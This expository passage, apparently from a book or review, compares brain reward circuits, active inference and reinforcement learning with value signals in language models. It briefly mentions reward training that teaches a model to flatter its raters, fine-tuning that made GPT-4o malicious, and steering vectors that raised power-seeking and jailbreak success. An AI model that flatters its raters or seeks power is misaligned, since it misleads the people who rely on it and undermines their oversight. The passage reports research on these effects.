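Barrett and Simmons's proposal belongs to a family of theories that challenge the separation between predicting and wanting. In active inference, developed by Karl Friston and others, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses. A thirsty person's brain predicts a hydrated body, the senses signal dehydration, and drinking removes the error. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes make the prediction come true. On this view, a desire is a prediction that a creature fulfils by acting. If this is right, training a system to predict might seem to give it the basis for wanting things, and perhaps for wanting them as people do.

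The mathematics shows where the wanting enters. An active inference agent compares its possible plans by their expected free energy, and favours the plan with the lowest. For a plan π it is

G(π) = −E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)] − E[ln p(o | C)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the agent will observe, q is the agent's beliefs, and E is the average over what the agent expects to happen if it follows the plan. The first term is lower for plans whose observations would change the agent's beliefs more, so it favours exploring. The second term captures preferences through the distribution p(o | C), which gives high probability to outcomes the agent seeks, such as being fed, and low probability to those it avoids. This distribution has the form of a prediction, but when the agent chooses a plan, its logarithm works like a score for how good each outcome is.

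The dark room problem shows why that second term is needed. A creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would ever happen, but real animals do not do this. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal whose evolution and body lead it to expect food and company would find starving alone in the dark very surprising. In the formula, the dark room scores badly on preferences, and the animal has nothing left to learn there after the first few minutes.

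The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that attempts to solve the problem within predictive coding either do not fit the evidence or would require impossible amounts of computation. He allows that Friston's general principle may escape this criticism, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true of real creatures. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press similarly argue that explaining the mind as the reduction of mismatch fails to account for key parts of thought and behaviour.

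People often expect one thing and want another, which makes it hard to treat wanting and expecting as a single prediction. If they were, a prisoner who is certain of spending tonight in a cell but longs to spend it at home would have to predict both. Active inference can describe this case by using q to represent what the prisoner expects and p(o | C) to represent what the prisoner wants, but this restores the old distinction between belief and desire in a new notation.

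For the question of shared goals, it matters little who wins this argument. Take a lizard and a penguin with exactly the same beliefs. Both know that a sunlit rock is warm and that the ice is cold, and both think that an unexplored cave is equally likely to be either. The only difference is that p(warm | C) is 0.9 for the lizard and 0.1 for the penguin. With these invented numbers, their expected free energies are:

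| Plan | Lizard | Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| go to the rock | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| go to the ice | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| explore the cave | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For both animals, the cave scores 1.20 on preferences, minus ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the information gained by finding out its temperature. The lizard goes to the rock and the penguin goes to the ice, even though they have the same objective, formula and beliefs and neither has made a mistake.

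The next-word loss has nothing corresponding to p(o | C), because it does not rank outcomes in the world. A defender of active inference might answer that a language model writes the words it predicts, so its predictions are its preferences. In that case, the model's preferences come from its training text and its prompt, so it would "prefer" threats when halfway through a blackmailer's letter.

### What post-training adds

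A company that wants an assistant must therefore train the predictive model further, and the first stage of that training often keeps the same loss function. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next word, but only in examples of the answers it should give. Alpaca, for example, is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious used the same kind of loss. This kind of loss can thus help make a model more useful or more harmful, depending on the examples.

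Reinforcement learning then changes the formula as well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings and to turn them into a reward r. Training then aimed to make this sum as large as possible:

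J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[ln π(text)]

Here x is the request, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy from before this stage. The first term favours answers with a high predicted ranking. The second penalises the model for drifting too far from the copy. The third is the next-word objective on ordinary text, which was the only objective in the earlier training. It is now optional, and Ouyang and colleagues included it in one version to protect the model's other abilities.

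During reinforcement learning, the model also writes the text that determines its reward, so its early words affect how well the answer turns out. Training can therefore reward the model for choosing words that steer the rest of the answer, which the next-word loss could not do. The model may learn to plan a helpful answer or to flatter the person who ranks it, and we cannot tell which from a high reward.

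Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting the next word, the task it was first trained on. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025) lists the next-word loss of several models on the sentences used in a reading study. The original LLaMA with 7 billion parameters averaged 4.88, while Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants made from it, averaged 5.38 and 5.26. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, Alpaca typically gave the actual next word about 40% less probability than LLaMA did. The training that turned LLaMA into these assistants therefore made it worse, on these sentences, at the objective it supposedly shares with the brain. The comparison covers only a few models, and a higher loss does not show what goals a model has.

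Two companies could start from the same predictor, with the same brain score, and train it with different rewards. One might reward answers that doctors judge to be accurate, and the other might reward answers that keep people talking longer. If a user asked about a worrying mole, the first reward would favor sending them to a clinic, and the second would favor asking another question.

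## Deep reinforcement learning agents and the brain's valuation circuits

Brains, like deep reinforcement learning agents, learn from reward, and the leading theory of how they do it comes largely from computer science. A network trained by reward is therefore a better candidate for sharing human motivation than one trained only to predict words, because its training includes something that counts as good or bad. Neuroscientists have found close parallels between the two kinds of learning, but these mostly concern how a system updates its estimates of value. Two systems can update their estimates in the same way while valuing different things.

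### The reward circuit

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to influence others. The dopamine neurons most closely tied to reward lie in two small areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of their fibres end in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) describes a rough division of labour there. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, learns how much reward to expect regardless of what the person does. The dorsal striatum is more involved when the person has to choose an action to get the reward.

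The striatum also receives signals from across the cortex, and the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains how dopamine produces learning by changing the connections that carry them. Suppose a rat presses a lever and food unexpectedly appears. The dopamine neurons fire in a burst, and the dopamine strengthens whichever connections into the striatum were active just before the food came, so the sight of the lever has a stronger effect next time. This happens at neurons with D1 dopamine receptors. Dopamine changes connections in the opposite direction at the other main class of striatal neurons, which have D2 receptors.

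The usual account of valuation also includes two areas of the frontal lobe. Researchers link the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with working out how much an option is worth, and the orbitofrontal cortex seems to help with values that an animal has to infer. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) taught rats that one neutral cue followed another, and only later paired one of the cues with a reward. When they tested the rats, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected the inferred value, with support from orbitofrontal activity.

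### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning is a method from machine learning in which a learner compares what it expected a moment ago with what it has reason to expect now:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the current situation, or state, and V(s) is the total future reward that the learner expects from it. The learner receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error is δ, and the learning rate α sets how far each error shifts the estimate V(s).

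Suppose a mouse hears a tone and then smells an odour that often comes before water. With invented numbers, let the tone have a value of 2 and the odour a value of 5, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. When the odour arrives there is no water yet, so r = 0 and

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5

The tone's value rises from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.25. The mouse has learned about the tone before getting any water, because the odour predicted more reward than the tone had. With repetition, value spreads back from the water to the odour and from the odour to the tone.

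Dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error δ. They fire more when an outcome exceeds expectations and fall silent when it falls short, according to the standard view summarised in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026, The Transmitter).

A learner can attach values to states, as in the example, or to actions. In an actor/critic model, a "critic" learns how good each state is, and an "actor" uses the critic's errors to adjust how often it takes each action. Q-learning has no critic and learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Colas and colleagues designed a task to distinguish these methods. Participants chose what to do at some steps, and the computer moved them on at others. The analysis included the 35 of 39 participants who learned well enough. Prediction errors about states appeared in the substantia nigra and both parts of the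 striatum, and errors about actions appeared throughout the striatum. The human brain therefore seems to use both methods in parallel.

### Learning the whole range of rewards

The rule above learns only an average. If a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, V settles around 5, the same as for a certain reward of 5. Distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed to improve their agents, also keeps track of how much rewards vary. One version uses many units, each with its own learning rates for good surprises (α⁺) and bad ones (α⁻). In the gamble between 0 and 10, a unit stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes balance:

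½ × α⁺ × (10 − V) = ½ × α⁻ × (V − 0)

Solving for V gives

V = 10τ, where τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones has τ = 0.75 and settles at 7.5, while a unit with the reverse bias has τ = 0.25 and settles at 2.5. Statisticians call these values expectiles, and the expectile for τ = 0.5 is the ordinary average. If the reward were always 5, every unit would settle at 5, so the spread of the units' estimates reflects the spread of the rewards.

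Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons in mice do something similar. As *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises their evidence, neurons differed in their reversal point, the size of reward at which a neuron's response switches from a dip to a burst. Neurons that responded relatively strongly to good surprises tended to have higher reversal points, as optimistic units should, and the range of rewards could be reconstructed from the whole group. The later paper proposes a mechanism for this pattern, in which neurons scale their responses to reward and this scaling produces the asymmetry.

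In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) found that the same code helped to explain the activity of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, where some neurons were more optimistic than others. According to *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, the mixture of optimism and pessimism depends on where in the striatum a dopamine neuron's fibres end. Simulated learners based on neurons that connect to the core of the nucleus accumbens estimated rewards accurately, while those based on neurons that connect to the outer striatum consistently underestimated them.

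The most detailed test is in the striatum. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, taught thirsty mice the meaning of six odours. Two meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres, and two meant either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The fixed and variable rewards have the same average, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Yet the activity of 13,997 neurons recorded in 12 mice distinguished them, which should not happen in a circuit that stored only the average. Two odours with the same range of rewards produced more similar activity than two odours with the same average and different ranges. When Lowet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine inputs, the information about the range became disorganised, although the striatum still represented the average.

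They also found that D1 neurons mainly represent the upper end of the range of rewards and D2 neurons the lower end. In their model, D1 activity rises as the expected reward rises, and D2 activity falls. So two sets of neurons in the same structure encode value with opposite signs. To know which sign means "good", a researcher has to look at how each set affects actions. D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them, as *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* explains.

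### The dispute over dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a serious rival to the prediction-error theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They suggested that animals learn by looking backwards. When something important happens, such as food arriving, the animal checks its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. In their account, dopamine signals that the current event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause. They named this signal ANCCR (pronounced "anchor") and ran 11 tests in which they expected it to behave differently from a prediction error.

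In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction error, the dopamine response to the sugar should start high and then fall slightly, because the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it rose in every mouse. In another test, mice had learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a sound, and Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking. The standard rule predicts a smaller dopamine response to the sound, since a later reward is worth less, but the response did not change significantly. The sound still triggered dopamine long after the researchers stopped the sugar and the mice stopped licking for it.

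Defenders of temporal-difference learning replied that these predictions depend on how a model represents the time between trials. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), giving mice extra rewards without warning weakened both the licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but giving them extra rewards with a separate cue did not. The paper concludes that this result contradicts ANCCR and that a temporal-difference model with a suitable representation of the waiting time can explain it. In January 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answered that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case every reward would still follow a cue and ANCCR would also predict little change.

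A month later, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* raised another problem for the standard theory. The amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so giving more rewards over a fixed period produced no more learning. The paper derives this from backward-looking learning and reports that an extended temporal-difference model could not reproduce it.

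The newest evidence about the circuit favours the older theory, temporal-difference learning. Mesa describes work by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard, who used light to stimulate D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst and, shortly afterwards, a dip, even in mice with no training. The circuit thus roughly subtracts what was happening a moment ago from what is happening now, which is the calculation temporal-difference learning requires. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the result does not entirely rule it out, because ANCCR also involves a difference between current and previous value.

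Some dopamine signals may have little to do with value. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, dopamine also tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, before the rats had any reason to care about them. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports another kind of error, about movement, in the tail of the striatum. This signal strengthens whatever response a mouse keeps making to a sound. It cannot teach a mouse to seek rewards on its own, but together with reward prediction errors it helps turn a successful response into a stable habit.

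These findings complicate comparisons with machines. If dopamine also responds to surprises about neutral events, a network's error signal, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, could closely resemble the dopamine signal without having anything to do with reward.

### Atari players in the scanner

*Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021) compares a reward-trained network with the brains of people doing the same task. Six people each played three Atari games in an fMRI scanner, for an hour and a half per game. In Pong, the player hits a ball past an opponent's paddle; in Enduro, overtakes cars on a road; and in Space Invaders, shoots at rows of alien ships while dodging their missiles.

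The network was a deep Q-network, which applies Q-learning to images. It takes the last four frames of the game, passes them through four hidden layers and outputs a value for each available action. It then picks the action with the highest value. Cross and colleagues trained a separate network on each game, using only the game's rewards and no human data. Afterwards they ran the frames from each person's play through the network, so the network and the brain received the same input.

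When people steered left or right, the network tended to assign a higher value to the direction they chose. A simple classifier could also predict from the network's hidden layers whether a person was about to move left or right, with an accuracy of 84% in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. But people went without pressing anything much more often than the network did. Cross and colleagues attribute this to the effort of moving, which affects people but not the network.

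An encoding model then predicted each voxel's activity from the hidden layers. It succeeded along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from visual cortex towards the top of the brain and helps guide movement, and in the posterior parietal cortex, where that stream leads. It also succeeded in motor and premotor areas, which control and prepare movements. Its predictions were better in the dorsal stream than in the ventral stream, the object-recognition pathway that most studies of vision networks examine.

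Cross and colleagues compared these predictions with four controls:

- the person's left- and right-hand button presses
- a simple statistical summary of the pixels
- a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the screen without any information about rewards or actions
- a deep Q-network trained on one of the other two games.

The right deep Q-network beat all four in every participant but one, with the clearest advantage in parietal cortex. Its advantage over the autoencoder suggests that learning from reward added something beyond a good description of the screen. When the main models were compared on the same activity, though, the autoencoder and the pixel summary each explained some of it that the deep Q-network could not.

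Further analyses showed that in Pong, the network's later layers and all the brain areas tested mainly represented the positions and movements of the ball and paddles. In Enduro, the sky and road change colour with the weather and the time of day, but these changes are irrelevant to steering. Activity in parietal areas best matched the network features that were least sensitive to them. The brain and the network therefore share a compact description of what matters for playing, which is more than most studies of vision or language have shown.

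### Where the game's values appeared

A separate analysis used the network's output, and so its own readout. For each moment of play, Cross and colleagues calculated how much better an action was than the average of all the available actions:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average of Q over all actions

They then searched the whole brain for activity that tracked this number for the better of the two steering moves, and found it in premotor cortex, the neighbouring supplementary motor area, and primary visual and motor cortex. The premotor result was significant in all six people for Enduro, in five for Pong and in three for Space Invaders.

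Cross and colleagues report no such match in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the striatum. This is weak evidence that the network's values are absent there. Subtracting V(s) removes the overall value of the situation, which the ventral striatum would be expected to track on the actor/critic account. The study was also designed to test how the brain represents the state of a game, and six participants is a small sample for detecting a faint signal. Still, a good match in areas that prepare movements does not show whether the brain's valuation circuit resembles the network, because the value of an action can guide movement without revealing the motive behind it.

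Cross and colleagues separately tested how well each of the 64 filters, or feature detectors, in the network's third layer predicted brain activity. In Enduro, a filter that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors in every participant. A filter that detected the on-screen score was among the worst in five of the six. Cross and colleagues explain that the score changes when the player earns a reward but does not cause the reward, so it doesn't help the player decide how to steer. If so, the score filter's poor performance is not direct evidence about how the brain responds to reward.

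However, Cross and colleagues had pasted the same picture of the scoreboard over the real one in every Enduro frame before running the frames through the network. A filter that responds to the score would have had little to respond to, which may be enough to explain its poor performance.

Their reason for freezing the scoreboard is more informative about motivation than the filter. Enduro stops giving points once the player has passed enough cars (200 on the first level) and shows flags on the scoreboard until the next in-game day. The network had learned that the flags mean no more reward, so its values became meaningless for up to a couple of minutes, while the participants still had to steer and avoid other cars. Covering the flags made sense in a study of how the brain represents a road, but it also removed a period when the network's reward no longer matched the people's task.

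### Stronger networks and richer models

In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) repeated the main result with 23 people and three deep Q-networks of increasing sophistication. All three networks predicted activity along the dorsal stream and into motor areas. The most advanced, SEED, predicted it best, especially in parietal and premotor cortex. SEED has a memory for earlier moments in the game, and most of its advantage came from the layer after that memory. It also plays far better than people do, averaging 768 points against the participants' 70 in Breakout, a game about knocking down bricks with a ball. A closer match to the brain therefore does not require human-like scores.

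Haberland and colleagues divided the cortex into visual, temporal, parietal, motor, premotor and lateral prefrontal regions for their detailed comparisons. Like the original study, their larger one did not include the striatum or ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

Deep Q-networks learn which actions lead to reward in each situation, without an explicit account of how the game works. People seem to form such an account quickly, learning for example that keys open doors or that touching a certain creature is fatal. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) tested a model that learns this kind of "theory" of each game and uses it to plan. In fMRI recordings of people learning Atari-style games, they found signs of the theory in prefrontal cortex. When the model revised its theory, activity changed in prefrontal cortex, in visual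 areas at the back of the brain and in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain.

This extends the comparison to the prefrontal cortex, but it shows knowledge of the game there, including what counts as winning, rather than a desire to win.

*From Interaction to Abstraction* compared several kinds of system with people's behaviour and fMRI recordings in games of this kind. The systems included reward-trained agents and a large reasoning model, which is a language model that works through problems in steps. The reasoning model came closest to people. If a model that was not trained on these games' rewards matches the brain better than the reward-trained agents do, much of the match must come from representing the game rather than from learning to value its points.

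### Mice with a joystick

In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) could compare individual neurons with individual network units. They taught thirsty mice to move an object around a 10 cm by 10 cm arena with a joystick, giving them a drop of water when the object reached a zone in the centre. They also trained 1,620 versions of an actor/critic network in a simulation of the same task, with a reward for reaching the same zone.

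Some units in the networks tracked the value of the object's position, and others tracked the policy, meaning which way to move from each position. The networks that performed best had many units of both types. Imaging of six regions on the upper surface of the mouse brain revealed similar neurons, particularly in the posterior parietal cortex. Both types generally became more common with learning in the mice and the networks.

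The evidence is stronger for policy neurons than for value neurons. Among neurons that responded to both the position and the movement of the object, 17.4% matched the policy, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. Among neurons that responded to position, 22.9% matched its value, compared with 17.9% expected by chance, a statistically reliable but small difference.

It is also hard to separate value from geography in this task. The only reward is at the centre, so the value of a position is just

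V(s) = E[γᵀ⁻ᵗ]

where T − t is the time left until the object reaches the centre. A neuron that tracked this time would count as a value neuron even if it had no role in wanting water. Suhaimi and colleagues partly addressed this with rewards of two sizes. Neurons' preferred positions were then unevenly distributed between the two sides with different rewards, compared with two control sides, in both the mice and the networks.

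Makino and Suhaimi (2025), in *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, later found neurons across the upper cortex that carried reward prediction errors. These signals emerged as the mice learned, and they changed when the researchers changed the rewards. Experiments that change the rewards are more relevant to motivation than a comparison with fixed rewards, because they show which activity depends on what the animal is working for. But in the joystick study, the mouse and the network pursued the same goal because the researchers had given it to both.

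### One rule, opposite rewards

The temporal-difference rule works with any reward r. Suppose two networks learn to play Pong. Network A gets a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, and network B gets the reverse. Both learn from the same three rallies, with a learning rate α of 0.5 and all values starting at 0. Each rally ends as soon as the player acts, so there is no later value to add, and the prediction error is r − Q, the reward minus the action's estimated value.

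| What happened | A's error | A's new value for the action | B's error | B's new value for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit the ball, won the point | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| let the ball pass, lost the point | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| hit the ball, won the point | +0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

A now prefers hitting the ball (0.75 against −0.5), and B prefers letting it pass (0.5 against −0.75). They used the same rule and learning rate and had the same experience, and each surprise was the same size for both.

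The same holds for longer sequences when the networks learn state values from the same experience. If B's values are the negatives of A's before an update, then

δ_B = −r − γV_A(s′) + V_A(s) = −δ_A

and they are still the negatives of A's afterwards. In practice, two networks that chose their own moves would soon have different experiences, but neither would have any reason to abandon the rule.

Like the two pension chatbots, these networks could share much of their representation, since both must represent the ball's position, and either might predict activity in a person's parietal cortex. A network trained to lose would be a useful fifth control for Cross and colleagues' experiment. Their control network trained on another game differed in both images and rewards from the network trained on the game people were playing, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. If a losing network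 predicted brain activity as well as a winning one, the match would come from their shared representation of the game. If it predicted worse, especially in the striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, that would be evidence that the match depends on what people were trying to achieve. Losing at Pong is much easier than winning, so a fair test would have to make the two tasks equally hard.

Uchida's team has shown that the brain's learning circuit depends little on the nature of the reward. In some of their mice, they followed an odour with direct stimulation of the dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead of with water. The D1 neurons gradually responded more strongly to the odour, as they do when it predicts water, even though the stimulation did not relieve thirst. Kauê Costa, who led the study of neutral cues, told Mesa that the claim would be stronger if the stimulation were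 also shown to change what the mice choose.

A shared rule can still produce some similarity in how two systems pursue things. A machine and a person could be equally impatient and equally fond of gambling even if they valued entirely different things. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth about 7.3 now, whether it is food or points. Uchida's team suggests that the balance between the burst and the dip in dopamine neurons may set this discount in mice, which would help explain why some individuals are more impatient than others. Attitudes to risk could carry over too. A learner that chose by its optimistic estimate of 7.5 would prefer the gamble between 0 and 10 to a certain 6, while one that chose by its pessimistic estimate of 2.5 would take the 6.

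What a network or a brain finds worth having depends on the source of its reward, r. A programmer chooses the reward for a deep Q-network, so its source is known exactly. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how a reward gets its value in the brain. Even in Cross and colleagues' experiment, the network's reward was game points, whereas the participants received $40 a day for taking part.

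## Value signals and preferences inside language models

A deep Q-network assigns a value to each action it could take, and those values determine what it does. A language model outputs only probabilities for the next word, so researchers have to look for valuation in its internal activity or infer it from its answers. Of the several candidate signals they have found, some predict whether the model will succeed at a task, and others represent what people feel or care about. A few change what the model chooses, and only those could be value signals in the full sense, which track how much an option is worth to the system itself.

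### Predictions of success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) makes the most explicit comparison with the brain's reward circuit. Xu and colleagues worked mainly with versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family, that had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each layer of such a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers (3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter version), and the paper calls each position in the list a neuron.

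They defined the value of a partly written answer s as

V(s) = P(the final answer is correct | the model continues from s)

To look for this quantity, they used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a small separate network that estimates V from the activity of one layer. The final reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then took the probe's estimate at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

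For each neuron, Xu and colleagues then added up the sizes of the weights connecting it to the probe, and pruned the neurons with the smallest totals. The estimates stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the neurons left, or about 36 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers named the remaining neurons "value neurons".

The value neurons' accuracy was modest. When comparing a question that a model went on to answer correctly with one it got wrong, they gave the higher estimate to the first about 67% of the time, on average across four small models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and using question length alone gave 62%. In the smallest model, question length predicted correctness better than the neurons did on both sets. The estimates were more accurate at the end of a finished answer, where the figure was mostly above 80% on another set of maths problems.

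Xu and colleagues identified the "dopamine neurons" with a second probe. They divided each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer several times from each break, and used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. If 2 of 10 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is about +0.6. They trained the probe to predict these errors from the model's activity during the paragraph, using only errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, and again a few neurons were enough. In the examples shown, neuron 1,517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. But averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, predicted and actual errors correlated at only 0.28.

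To test whether the model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero. Doing this in layer 2 reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, from 75.2% to 37.0%, and doing it in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%. When they instead zeroed the same number of random neurons in layer 2, accuracy was 77.0%. Factual recall changed much less when the value neurons in layer 2 were zeroed. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

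So the neurons seem to matter for reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model reasons badly *because* it has lost its estimate of success. Early damage has more chances to spread in a long solution than in a factual answer, which may take only a few words. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large. That overlap probably doesn't fully explain the result, since zeroing neurons chosen for very large activity left accuracy at 76.0%. Xu and colleagues also use the brain analogy "without establishing a biological correspondence".

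"Value" here means the expected chance of giving an answer that is correct by the researchers' standard. A model can estimate this chance without wanting to succeed, just as a student can see that an exam question is beyond them and not mind. A model that was trying to fail would need the same estimate, but a high value would mean it was likely to miss its goal. The signal also existed at least partly before reinforcement learning. Roughly 44% of the value neurons in the reinforcement-trained models were already value neurons in the Qwen model they came from, compared with 1% expected by chance.

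*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a similar signal in a small Qwen model trained to move through a maze described in text. One emoji in the maze brought a reward and another a punishment, and neither had obvious good or bad associations. The model's activity on rewarded and punished routes differed along what was nearly a single axis. Outside the maze, activity along this axis tracked whether the model had answered maths questions correctly. Pushing the activity towards the punished end made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-correction. The push also worked on copies that had never seen the maze, so training apparently used an axis that already existed.

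The researchers think the axis tracks whether things are going well for the model, given its goals. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of such findings, Williams (2026) points out that a cool-headed chess player can track how a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Williams adds that the researchers report no separate values for the options available to the model, which it would need to choose by comparing them.

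### A map of human values

Language models also represent in detail what people care about. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence, power and security. They collected a model's replies to 26,334 real user queries, with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed that value. The average difference in the first model's internal activity between replies that did and replies that didn't gave a "value vector", a direction associated with expressing the value. Vectors from the uninstructed replies represent "intrinsic" values, which the model picked up in training, and vectors from the instructed replies represent "prompted" values.

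Adding these vectors to the activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answers to a standard questionnaire. On a six-point scale, scores for the matching value rose by an average of 1.74 points with the intrinsic vectors and 2.21 with the prompted ones. When Han and colleagues removed what the two had in common, the intrinsic effect fell to 0.47 but the prompted effect was still 1.62. The prompted vectors seem to include a general push towards following instructions, so some of what looks like a change of values under a prompt may be obedience. Adding only that push to a Llama model raised the success rate of one set of attacks on its safety training from 13.3% to 97.2%.

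The shared parts of the ten vectors roughly form the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with benevolence close to universalism and far from achievement. This is good evidence that the model represents how human values relate to one another. It is much weaker evidence about which values the model itself has, because the same model contains vectors for both benevolence and power, and the researchers could strengthen either. On a benchmark of text-based games, strengthening power led to more power-seeking and more ethical violations, and strengthening benevolence led to less of both. (Han and colleagues also use the term "value neurons", but for units that help a model express human values, not for units that predict a correct answer.)

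### How models rate gains and losses

A model that has read millions of accounts of winning and losing can readily put a number on how a loss would feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to do so, following the design of an earlier experiment with people. The models rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In a separate task, they chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. The researchers ran each model as 30 or more simulated participants and fitted curves of the form

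rating = β × (amount)^ρ

with separate values of β for gains and losses. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling. If it is less than 1, each extra pound matters less than the one before.

When the models rated one outcome at a time, their curves bent the same way as people's but far more sharply. The standard human estimate of ρ, which comes from choices, is about 0.88, so doubling a prize makes it worth about 84% more. For the nine post-trained models, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At the values fitted to GPT-4o mini, the rating for winning £12 is at most about 13% higher than for winning 20p.

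The models differed from people more clearly in how they rated losses. People in the same rating task react about equally to gains and losses of the same size, but eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. A tenth model, which had no post-training, did much the same, so training models to be agreeable is probably not the only cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have inherited the pattern from human language, which uses positive emotion words more often than negative ones. If so, the models' ratings reflect how people talk about gains and losses rather than how people feel about them.

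The pattern also depended on the prompt format. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other.

The ratings were a poor guide to choices. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it paid less. People typically weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains when they choose, but the models weighed them only 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily. A formula based on a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than one based on money. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that this does not prove ratings and choices draw on separate values, because every choice involves a comparison and a rating made alone does not. But nothing in the results suggests that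 the reported feelings drive the choices.

### Coherent preferences and their stability

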